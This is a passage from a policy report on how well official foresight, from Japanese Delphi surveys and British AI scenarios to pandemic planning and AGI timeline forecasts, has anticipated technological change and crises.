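*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) counts the topics that mention AI in the Delphi surveys. There were 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then 10, 5 and 1 in the next three surveys, and none in 2010. Two years later, neural networks began to beat other methods of image recognition by a wide margin. The number of AI topics recovered to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

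Japan's experts foresaw AI early but had stopped listing it by the time it began to work well. A keyword search can miss topics that describe AI in other words, but the pattern is clear enough. The organisers choose topics a few years before they publish, and 岸本 and 富澤 connect the two peaks with periods of general enthusiasm for AI. Experts in the 1980s imagined a workstation that did a secretary's job and an AI that advised parents and children at home, and many people now use chatbots for similar things.

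More recent surveys cover very large changes. A 2019 topic, a society in which AI is widespread and 30 per cent of people of working age do not work, scored 62 for importance. In 2025, a general AI that outperforms experts scored 79, and measures to deal with AI surpassing humans scored 78. The experts surveyed gave a higher score, 86, to using AI to create jobs and halve working hours.

Planners have been better at predicting what people would be able to do than which technology would make it possible. In 1971, Japanese experts expected a worldwide, real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Their dates were too early and they didn't mention the internet, but they foresaw the services. In 1992, they expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004. That forecast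 failed because another technology took ISDN's place. The 1992 forecasts also included optical gyroscopes for car navigation, but drivers got satellite navigation instead.

A government that prepares for AI software that can do most junior office work may still be right even if the software works quite differently from today's models. But if it builds its plan around a particular chip or method, it could end up with obsolete technology, like an ISDN network.

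### Dates

Yokoo reports that the panels did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic came true. The 70 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone can predict when a technology will arrive. The predicted dates for individual topics were sometimes far too early and sometimes far too late.

Experts have repeatedly pushed back their forecasts for a treatment that stops cancer from spreading, always placing it 15 to 21 years away. In 1977 they expected it in 1993. Later surveys listed it under two fields, each with its own date: 1999 and 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey.

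Respondents to the sixth survey made the opposite mistake with cloning, expecting scientists to be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. Just after the poll, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had already done so with Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a well-informed minority. If a tenth of the respondents had expected a cloned sheep within a year, the published date might have been the same.

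Asking experts twice can make this worse. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that experts moved about a fifth of the dates back by two years or more in the second round of a later survey. Some of the agreement among experts comes from showing them one another's answers, though a minister may take it for knowledge.

Technologies fairly often arrive earlier than experts expect. When panels checked the first five surveys after about 20 years, 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had expected to take longer had already come true, at least partly. In the life sciences, this happened with 29 of the 46 topics from 1992 that experts had placed after 2010. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived early. Yokoo suspects that people assume an ambitious medical goal must take a long time, and considers Delphi surveys generally unsuited to predicting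 discontinuities.

Experts in the same surveys predicted a cure that stayed out of reach for decades and a breakthrough that came 18 years earlier than they expected. A planner therefore can't correct expert dates for AI by moving them all earlier or all later.

### Effects, and failures to act

Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, argues that counting how many topics came true is the wrong test because people can act on a forecast. In 1972, Japanese ministries used the survey results to signal to companies that they should invest in the fax machine, so its later success was partly due to policy. A government might also drop a technology it decides is undesirable, and the forecast would then count as a failure even if the decision was wise.

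For some topics that did not come true, the main obstacle was not technical. In 1992, experts expected Japan to be disposing of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. It was not, and the panel attributed this to social problems, which more accurate technical forecasts would have done little to solve. The panels also do not score whether the government prepared for the topics that did come true, so a country could do well on this measure and still be unprepared.

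The Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament uses a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer, which concentrates on the effects of technology. The committee first used it in 2013 and repeated the exercise in 2018 and 2026. EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, describes the method in *Radical Technology Inquirer*. Analysts choose 100 emerging technologies and consider how each could change society over 20 years, asking how people will eat, move, work, learn and make decisions.

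In *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) compare the 100 technologies with 20 areas of society, such as passenger transport, health care and power structures. For each area they describe the dominant way of doing things and its challengers, which in transport might be private cars and fleets of self-driving taxis. They also look for technologies that remove a bottleneck in several areas at once, since these could have much larger effects than anyone would expect from looking at one industry.

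The team used generative AI in most steps of the 2026 edition, after trying it on a single technology, humanoid robots, in 2024 and 2025. The appendices run to more than 2,000 pages, which the team wrote mainly for other AI systems to search. Using AI makes it practical to cover 2,000 pairs, but it could also reproduce a weakness of the Delphi surveys. Language models are trained on existing writing, so their output may reflect the conventional view of a technology more than a prescient minority's.

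In 2016, the committee followed up its first edition, published in 2013, with a preliminary study of how the technologies had developed. Three years is too short to test claims about 20 years of social change, particularly for technologies that had barely left the laboratory. The fairest test of the 2013 edition will come in the early 2030s.

### American trends and productivity

The US National Intelligence Council, which published its *Global Trends* reports about every four years from 1997 to 2021, recognized the internet's importance. *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, reported that most experts considered the information technology revolution the most significant global transformation since the industrial revolution.

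The council was less successful at predicting which technologies would matter next. For the edition that looked ahead to 2025, it commissioned *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which chose six: the biology of ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network). Energy storage was a good choice, but the list left out machine learning and smartphones, even though the iPhone had gone on sale the year before. In its 2021 edition, which looked ahead to 2040, the council gave AI a prominent place and mentioned systems that might one day match or exceed human understanding.

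A published academic review, which the council commissioned for *Global Trends 2030* (2012), found that the series' first four editions tended to get the direction of change right but underestimate its speed. The reviewers' main example was China's rise, so the finding is better evidence about geopolitics than about technology, though Japanese experts also underestimated the speed of progress in cloning.

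Fiscal forecasters have a harder task, because they must estimate how technology will affect growth. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3 per cent for about a decade, as firms learnt to make and use computers. Official forecasters had largely expected the old rate to continue. The rise in the growth rate was roughly 15 times the boost that the CBO now expects from AI.

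Forecasters had adjusted to the boom by the time it ended. In January 2001, the CBO projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, but the government ran deficits. Most of the error came from new tax cuts and spending, but a weaker economy also contributed. Productivity growth fell back to about its old rate after 2004. In *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record*, a regular review of its own accuracy, the agency names changes in the productivity trend as a main source of large errors, along with recessions and oil prices.

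The Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly overestimated British productivity growth after the financial crisis, expecting it to return to something like its earlier rate. In November 2017 the office cut its forecast for annual productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Over five years, a cut of that size lowers projected output by about 3.5 per cent for a given number of hours worked.

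In both countries, forecasters recognised a new trend only after several years of data. Waiting was reasonable because the statistics are noisy, and announcing a new era after every good year would have led to more errors. With the same approach, however, a fiscal baseline would probably not show an AI boom, or the failure of one, until years after it began.

### How official AI scenarios have aged

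The British scenarios run to 2030, but events have already tested some of their assumptions. When officials at the Government Office for Science wrote the first edition in 2023, they described leading AI models as limited in planning, reasoning, memory and mathematics, and warned that parts of their work might soon be out of date. The government didn't publish it until April 2025, so some of it was already out of date when readers outside government first saw it.

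Officials got several important things right. They expected a few large technology companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and these companies still do. They thought highly capable open models, whose weights anyone can download, could also emerge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since become the leader in open models. Officials also expected general systems to become harder to test for safety, and in 2026 their successors reported that this had happened.

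The slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", has been the least accurate so far. In it, AI improves only somewhat after the early 2020s and investors look elsewhere. AI has already improved far more than that. The Government Office for Science reports in the new edition that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. Investors could still be disappointed by 2030.

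The other scenarios are harder to score, because events fit parts of several. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies automate work with capable but narrow systems. Companies are now automating work with general ones, so officials may have predicted the effect correctly but not the technology. They also included a scenario in which highly general systems quickly become part of the economy and nobody can evaluate any one system across all its uses. The five scenarios differ so much that at least one was likely to resemble 2026, so the officials' specific findings, such as the one about market dominance, deserve more credit than a scenario that looks familiar.

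In June 2026 officials raised the bottom of the range. At the new lowest level, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Five months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, that confirmed the proof.

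Alpöge, a professional mathematician, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because of his guidance, the proof does not show that AI can drive a breakthrough autonomously. The official wording is still correct on that point, but only because it includes the word "autonomously". An AI that outpaces an expert in the final stage of solving a famous problem is doing much more than most readers would understand by "support".

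The low scenarios allow for some of this. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in fields where answers can be checked, and mathematics is one of them. But AI there is still poor at producing new insights, which is hard to reconcile with the work on the Riemann hypothesis unless nearly all the insight came from Alpöge.

The proof therefore makes the British low case harder to defend in mathematics, much as progress in software had already overtaken the OECD's stalling trajectory. Neither result is strong evidence about robots or care work. Officials could set the lowest plausible level separately for each ability, as Hobbs and colleagues do in their nine-part scale, and raise the levels for software and mathematics more often than the rest.

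### Remembered failures

People who argue about forecasting tend to cite famous mistakes, such as the prediction of flying cars or an expert's claim that there was no market for home computers. These are poor evidence of how often planners fail, because people rarely retell dull forecasts that came true. Citing only successes, such as the fax machine, could just as easily make planners look good.

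A better method is to collect forecasts before knowing how they turned out. Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 long-term forecasts from 17 documents for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and found 761 clear enough to assess. The researchers could verify the outcomes of only 435, leaving 43 per cent of the assessable forecasts without a result. The forecasts that are easiest to verify may not be typical, since a landing on Mars, for example, is easier to check than whether telephones have made people lonelier.

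### What the record supports

Fiscal bodies can fairly point to the many Japanese forecast topics that came true only in part, and to the decades when AI fell short of its promise. A forecaster who had raised Japan's growth forecast in 1987 to account for an AI boom would have been wrong for a very long time. But the productivity record gives fiscal bodies no reason to think they would notice a real change in time, whether growth sped up or slowed down.

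China's and Singapore's planners could cite the fax machine as proof that governments can help a technology succeed, but the ISDN network is a counterexample. Together, the two cases support setting goals for what people and firms should be able to do, with several technical routes to reach them.

The case of Dolly is a good reason for foresight units to describe an early breakthrough even when most experts expect a late one. The British record suggests that they should also check their slowest projections, which readers may assume are safe and realistic.

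Advisers who prioritize AGI can also cite Dolly the sheep and the empty AI list of 2010 as evidence that experts may not foresee a breakthrough even just before it happens. But they would also have to count the cancer treatment whose expected date experts pushed back in survey after survey. The record supports preparing for AGI to arrive earlier than most experts expect, but it doesn't support any particular year.

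Large errors about dates are the best historical argument for robust policies and for plans with triggers, since neither needs an exact date. These methods work less well when nobody has listed the technology or foreseen its main effect. If a Japanese planner in 2010 had chosen sensible signposts for every topic in the survey, none would have been about AI.

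## How well planners foresaw pandemics and other shocks

British planners anticipated a pandemic, whereas Japan's experts overlooked AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely considered the country one of the best prepared in the world. By June 2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people there. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

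### The disease British officials planned for

Officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger on their list and based their plans on it. In 2019, two of these scenarios covered infectious disease. The table compares them with what happened.

| | Influenza pandemic (2019 scenario) | Other new disease (2019 scenario) | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 820,000 | 200 | Over 225,000 by June 2023 |
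| People affected | 32.8 million ill | 2,000 ill | Over 90% of the population infected |
| Control of spread | Almost none | Contact tracing contains it | Lockdowns, mass testing and tracing, improvised from 2020 |

The influenza figure is based on half the population falling ill and 2.5 per cent of them dying. The figure for other diseases is based on the 2002 to 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. The influenza scenario has 4,100 times as many deaths, and officials had no scenario in between. They expected the influenza plans to work for any large pandemic.

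Planners' assumptions about control did more harm than their numerical estimates. The British government's 2011 strategy assumed that a new influenza virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, so officials aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. For other diseases, they assumed that contact tracing would work. They had therefore considered a huge outbreak that nobody could stop and a tiny one that a few contact tracers could stop, but not a huge one that a country might hold back with enough testing and quarantine. The British AI scenarios have a similar gap, because the most capable AI appears only alongside the worst security.

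Officials had also never assessed how a lockdown would affect the country. GDP fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. A government that might order banks and hospitals to stop using a compromised AI system would need to study the effects of that order as well as those of the fault.

The planners had a reasonable defence. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. It relied instead on adapting what it had. But SARS and MERS, both deadly coronaviruses, had already shown that the danger was real, and Hallett rejects the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". A third scenario would have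 taken only some staff time. The testing network needed for that scenario would have cost far more, and ministers could fairly have argued about whether to pay for it.

At least one of the plans may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received one.

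### What the exercises showed

Officials had several chances to find these gaps. In February 2016 they rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, whose scenario grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean response and a study of the costs and benefits of quarantine. The health department assigned none of the 12 to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the study. The Local Government Association, which represents local councils, first heard of the exercise in 2022.

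In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus early. The official report found that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers then asked for plans for pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on more radical ways to control transmission.

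Officials left both requests out of their work programme. The ministerial committee that had made the requests never met again, and the board in charge of the programme did not meet for a year from November 2018. Civil servants had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. They did finish a draft emergency bill, and in March 2020 Parliament passed a version of it within a week.

Some of the evidence about these failures comes from people with reputations to protect. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, blamed a "flawed doctrine" of coping with disaster rather than preventing it, but he had been responsible for that doctrine for 18 months when the virus arrived. Records of meetings and unfinished work are stronger evidence, because officials wrote them before anyone knew what would happen.

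Hallett also points to South Korea and Taiwan, which did better. After MERS, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan used its experience of SARS to scale up testing, quarantine and travel restrictions within days. Both countries differed from Britain in other ways, including public familiarity with such outbreaks, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how many deaths Britain would have avoided by preparing as they did. But their success does show that British officials were wrong to treat containment of a large outbreak as hardly worth planning for.

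### What Britain changed

Hallett made ten recommendations. She wanted officials to plan for a range of scenarios, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish the lessons within three months of each exercise. She also wanted outside experts to challenge official thinking regularly. She recommended that the government stop putting a single department in charge of emergencies that affect the whole country, and that an independent statutory body advise on preparedness.

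The UK Government (2025) accepted in its formal response that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. But *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers avoided several key proposals, including the statutory body, which Hallett considered the most important. They moved faster on the recommendation for a single ministerial committee on resilience. The prime minister set it up in July 2024, the month Hallett reported, and the UK Government marked the recommendation as closed a year later.

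The UK Government (2025) adopted a strategy for all kinds of emergency in its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. In its report on the plan's first year, the UK Government (2026) says its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government still writes one worst-case scenario for each risk, but it is reviewing whether to use several and will apply the results from 2027. It has also kept the system of lead departments, arguing that this makes accountability clear and puts the people with the most expertise in charge.

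The new checks on government plans could matter more for AI. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the official assessment of all 23 national response capabilities. Independent panels will examine preparations for the most serious crises, following a pilot in December 2025. The government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Its initial findings informed a strategy published in March 2026, but the full report is not due until winter 2026, long after the three-month deadline Hallett recommended.

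Covering more routes of infection will help with the next disease but not with an AI crisis. Outside panels could help with both if they examine AI. The British government lists AI among its longer-term challenges, with risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. Mengesha and colleagues object that officials treat it as a slow pressure on the country rather than a possible cause of sudden crises.

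### Singapore after SARS

SARS killed 33 people in Singapore in 2003, which gave the country more reason than Britain to remember the disease. The government afterwards introduced a colour-coded alert system for outbreaks and trained staff to trace contacts. In 2004 it also started a programme called Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, in which analysts use software to look for early signs of threats and share them between agencies. In 2019 it opened a 330-bed national centre for infectious diseases.

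This helped in early 2020. Singapore began checking the temperatures of travellers from Wuhan on 3 January, and its tracers, with help from the police and armed forces, quickly found and isolated many of the first cases. By the end of the year 29 people had died of Covid-19, equivalent to about 340 deaths in a population the size of Britain's, where more than 70,000 people died. It is hard to know how much horizon scanning contributed, because news of the outbreak was public by early January and from then on Singapore mainly needed beds, tests and tracers.

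Its preparations still suited SARS better than Covid-19. SARS had spread mostly in hospitals, from visibly ill people, so officials focused on hospitals and fevers. People with Covid-19 could infect others before they had symptoms. Until April 2020 the government advised healthy people not to wear masks.

The worst failure was in the dormitories where about 320,000 migrant workers lived, often a dozen or more to a room. Transient Workers Count Too, a charity that supports them, warned publicly in March 2020 that they were at risk of an outbreak. The virus spread through the dormitories within weeks. By December, tests showed that 47 per cent of the residents had been infected. Few died, largely because most were young, but many spent months confined to their dormitories. In a review published in 2023, the government acknowledged that it could have handled the dormitories better.

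Predicting that a respiratory virus would spread in crowded rooms did not require advanced foresight. Singapore had tracers and hospital beds, but officials gave too little early attention to the people living in those rooms, who had little political influence. Planners who track AI's effect on jobs could make the same mistake if they watch permanent employees and overlook freelancers or foreign workers, whose lost work may not appear in the unemployment figures.

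### Europe's dependence on Russian gas

Even clearer warnings preceded Europe's gas crisis of 2022. A dispute between Russia and Ukraine interrupted gas supplies to much of Europe for about two weeks in January 2009. Poland and the Baltic states argued for years that Russia could use gas as a weapon. In 2014 the European Commission tested what would happen if Russian supplies stopped for six months, and found that several eastern countries would face serious shortages.

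Lithuania acted on the danger by opening a floating terminal for liquefied gas in late 2014, so that it could buy from Norway, the United States and others. It stopped importing Russian gas in April 2022. Germany instead supported a second pipeline from Russia under the Baltic and, in 2015, let Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, take over Germany's largest gas storage site. By 2021 about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports came from Russia, and it had no liquefied gas terminal of its own.

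Russia cut gas deliveries through the summer of 2022. European wholesale prices, once around €20 per megawatt-hour, briefly passed €300. The German government announced support for households and firms worth up to €200 billion. It also changed the law to speed up the construction of gas terminals and opened its first floating one in December, less than ten months after deciding to build them. Households avoided rationing, helped by a mild winter and lower consumption.

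Germany had prepared poorly for this shock, but it limited the damage, at very high cost, because it could borrow heavily, change its laws and build quickly. A poorer country with the same dependence would have been much less able to improvise. Countries that rent AI from a few foreign firms face a similar choice between paying for an alternative early and trusting that they can find one in a crisis.

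### General capacity

A government can identify a danger, prepare for one form of it, or maintain general capacity that would help with many forms. Britain had identified a pandemic as a risk and prepared for influenza, but it had too little general capacity to test, trace and isolate. Its specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds, and Public Health England, the agency in charge of testing, called an outbreak of a few hundred cases "large scale".

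Where Britain did have general capacity, it responded quickly. Scientists at Oxford had been working on a MERS vaccine with a method they could adapt to other viruses, and regulators approved their Covid-19 vaccine before the end of 2020. On 20 March 2020, the government announced a furlough scheme that paid most of the wages of people whose work had stopped. The scheme opened to claims a month later and supported 11.7 million jobs. The tax authority could run it because employers already reported every employee's pay online, through a system built for collecting income tax.

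Furlough is encouraging evidence for anyone planning to support workers displaced by AI. Officials who already hold accurate records can start paying people in weeks, while building such a scheme from nothing might take years. But the records also determined who got help, and some people who had just changed jobs or become self-employed received nothing. A scheme that pays through employers would also miss workers whose employers no longer need them. A government could fix these gaps now by linking its records of employment, self-employment and benefits, which would also help in a recession.

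General capacity is hard to protect because it looks like waste in years without an emergency. British hospitals ran close to full every winter before Covid-19, and spare beds would have been an easy target for savings. The capacity also has to suit the emergency in some way, since extra hospital beds won't help if millions of office workers lose their jobs. Capability-based planning is one way to decide what capacity to keep for an AI crisis.

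### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pandemics recur, and scientists know what causes them. Britain had been through five influenza pandemics since 1918, so officials could base their assumptions about illness and death on real cases, though they chose badly among the known possibilities. But nobody has a record of earlier AI transformations from which to calculate how many people might lose their jobs, or for how long.

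The countries that handled Covid-19 best had learned from smaller outbreaks of similar diseases. Governments might learn from minor AI failures in the same way, but they could also draw the wrong lessons. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than British officials had expected, and Hallett thinks it gave them a false sense of security. If a wave of AI adoption eliminated few jobs, ministers could similarly conclude that the next wave would be harmless, even if it involved much more capable systems.

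In other respects governments are better placed with AI, because identifiable firms build the most powerful systems, using data centres that officials can locate, whereas a new virus can emerge from an animal market without anyone intending it. A government can require those firms to report what their systems can do, test the systems before release, or delay them. Prevention is therefore more promising than it was for influenza. But governments also depend on firms that may have commercial reasons to play down a danger, and most countries have no legal authority over the leading firms.

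Unlike a virus, AI also offers much that governments want, so holding it back would mean giving up some of those benefits. Furlough made sense because ministers expected most of the jobs to return once the virus was under control. If AI can do those jobs permanently, paying employers to keep workers on would only postpone deciding how those workers will live.

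## Whether planners can give dates and probabilities

AGI has no precedent, so planners who want a date for its arrival have to rely on forecasts. Central estimates range from about 2030 to 2116, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records on short-term questions). The survey counts a system as AGI if it is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The system must also do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues. Panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that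 such a system existed.

The table compares their answers with older forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed for RAND. These include a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, predictions on the website Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra's model of computing power.

| Forecast | Event | Central estimate | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 2060 in the 2022 survey |
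| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 2164 in the 2022 survey |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own test, which is easier than most | About 2033 | About 2070 in 2020 |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | About 2030 with newer data |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
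| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | |

The panel's dates, including 2050, are based on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80) and a 20 per cent chance by 2039. By the same rough calculation, AGI becomes more likely than not only around 2057.

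The panel also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, whether or not AGI exists. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would matter as much as agriculture did, and an 11 per cent chance that it would matter even more. These two outcomes, which total 35 per cent, are the nearest match to transformative AI. This figure is an average and the AGI figures are medians, so they are only loosely comparable, but the comparison suggests that some experts expect a transformation without AGI, or before it.

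Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner, within about one to four years. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. These leaders see models before they are released, but their companies also benefit when investors believe their predictions.

Planners need to know which date a forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the later dates when firms deploy it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A defence ministry should care most about when AGI first exists, and a pensions ministry about when it substantially affects jobs.

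### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task. Employers would need time to adopt such machines, but that probably wouldn't take 69 years. Even for the same event, different wording can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years.

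Sarma and colleagues cite a small body of evidence that forecasters also tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. The predicted date was 24 years away in both the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel. Japanese experts similarly predicted for decades that the cancer treatment was 15 to 21 years away.

Metaculus combines predictions from many people, who can update them whenever a new model comes out. It has a good record on short-term questions. But a question about when AGI will arrive has to be settled by a test that someone can check. Passing such a test is usually easier than achieving AGI in the full sense, so the dates Metaculus gives for AGI are probably too early.

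Cotra and others instead estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, then project when developers will be able to afford it. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many factors of ten. A thousandfold error would move the date by ten years if effective computing power doubled every year, but by only about two and a half years at the fifteenfold annual growth that Negele and colleagues describe. The projected date therefore depends on how long the present growth lasts as well as on the estimate for the brain.

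All these methods now give earlier dates than they did five years ago. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than the modellers had assumed, and other forecasters revised their estimates after major model releases. Sarma and colleagues consider this agreement a strong signal. The signal may be weaker because people who use different methods watch the same releases and often know one another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and finds that all had moved their estimates earlier but none seems especially reliable.

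Opinion can also reverse. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' estimates. Only one forecaster moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. A planning body that followed the latest opinion would have revised its plan in both directions within 18 months.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. They also rate forecasts of economic impact as weak, although pension and education planners need these forecasts most.

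### Two early tests

Two of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. In one, from spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had already happened.

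The other test concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on the panel, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of them, or help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's community certified the proof.

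This is some evidence about which experts to believe, though it doesn't show that 60 per cent was wrong. If each expert thought a solution was equally likely in every year until one came, those who gave 81 per cent would have expected about a 10 per cent chance in the first year, and those who gave 30 per cent about a 2 per cent chance. The early proof therefore favours the first group by more than four to one. The software result suggests that the typical expert was too cautious, and the proof is weak evidence for the same conclusion. But AI is strongest in software and mathematics, so we can't learn much from either test about when employers will need fewer people.

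### The dispute over official probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not assign likelihoods to its AI scenarios, and fiscal bodies publish one central path. Experts told the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future that the lack of probabilities in the government's scenarios for 2045 made it harder to set priorities (*Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa*, 2026). They also wanted officials to separate probable developments from unlikely ones that would do great damage.

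The committee agreed, and its chair, Anna Kontula, told parliament in May 2026 that politicians choose between priorities all the time and need to know how likely different futures are, according to the record in the Finnish Parliament's *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1* (2026). Kontula also argued that foresight can no longer rest on one probable future. A government can do both by judging how likely each of several futures is without relying on only one.

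Officials have good reasons to hesitate. An official number would look more solid than the evidence behind it, and politicians could use it selectively. A minister who wanted to postpone help for displaced workers could quote 2050 and omit the 20 per cent chance by 2039, while one who wanted money for data centres could quote 2033. An official date might also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that the industry turned into a target. A government that forecast AGI for 2035 might attract investment that brought it closer.

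Even specialists can mislabel a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The two differ, because if everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid", the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero. After critics noticed the error, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

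People who want probabilities reply that officials already give some scenarios more weight than others, but without telling anyone how. A health ministry that trains the usual number of radiologists, for example, is acting as though rapid progress in medical AI were unlikely. Mengesha and colleagues concede a similar point about their library of AI crises, to which they assign no probabilities. If every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios is in effect deciding how much weight each kind of outcome gets.

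Britain also publishes probabilities for other uncertain dangers. The news site The Record reports that officials put the chance of one kind of cyberattack over two years at 5 to 25 per cent. They can't know what hostile hackers intend, but they consider a rough figure better than none. Because cyberattacks are common and two years is a short time, this precedent supports rough figures for AI in the next few years better than it supports a date for AGI.

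The objections are convincing against a single official date, but much less so against rough weights that officials publish with their reasons. This is because officials who don't publish weights usually still rely on them, and nobody else can see or criticise them.

### What officials leave out of Britain's risk assessment

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, officials estimate the chance that a reasonable worst case will happen at least once during the assessment period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* converts this chance into a score from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning more than 25 per cent.

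Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, or with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The official method differs on both points. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets the threshold at a 1-in-100,000 chance over the next one to two years, not per year. The guidance also gives this chance as 0.00001 per cent, which is 1 in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

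The two-year horizon is also partly out of date. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reports that officials extended it to five years for non-malicious risks, such as pandemics. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister confirming in January 2023 that the main focus was the next five years. Even five years is much shorter than the 20-year horizon given in the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, which describes an early version of the assessment.

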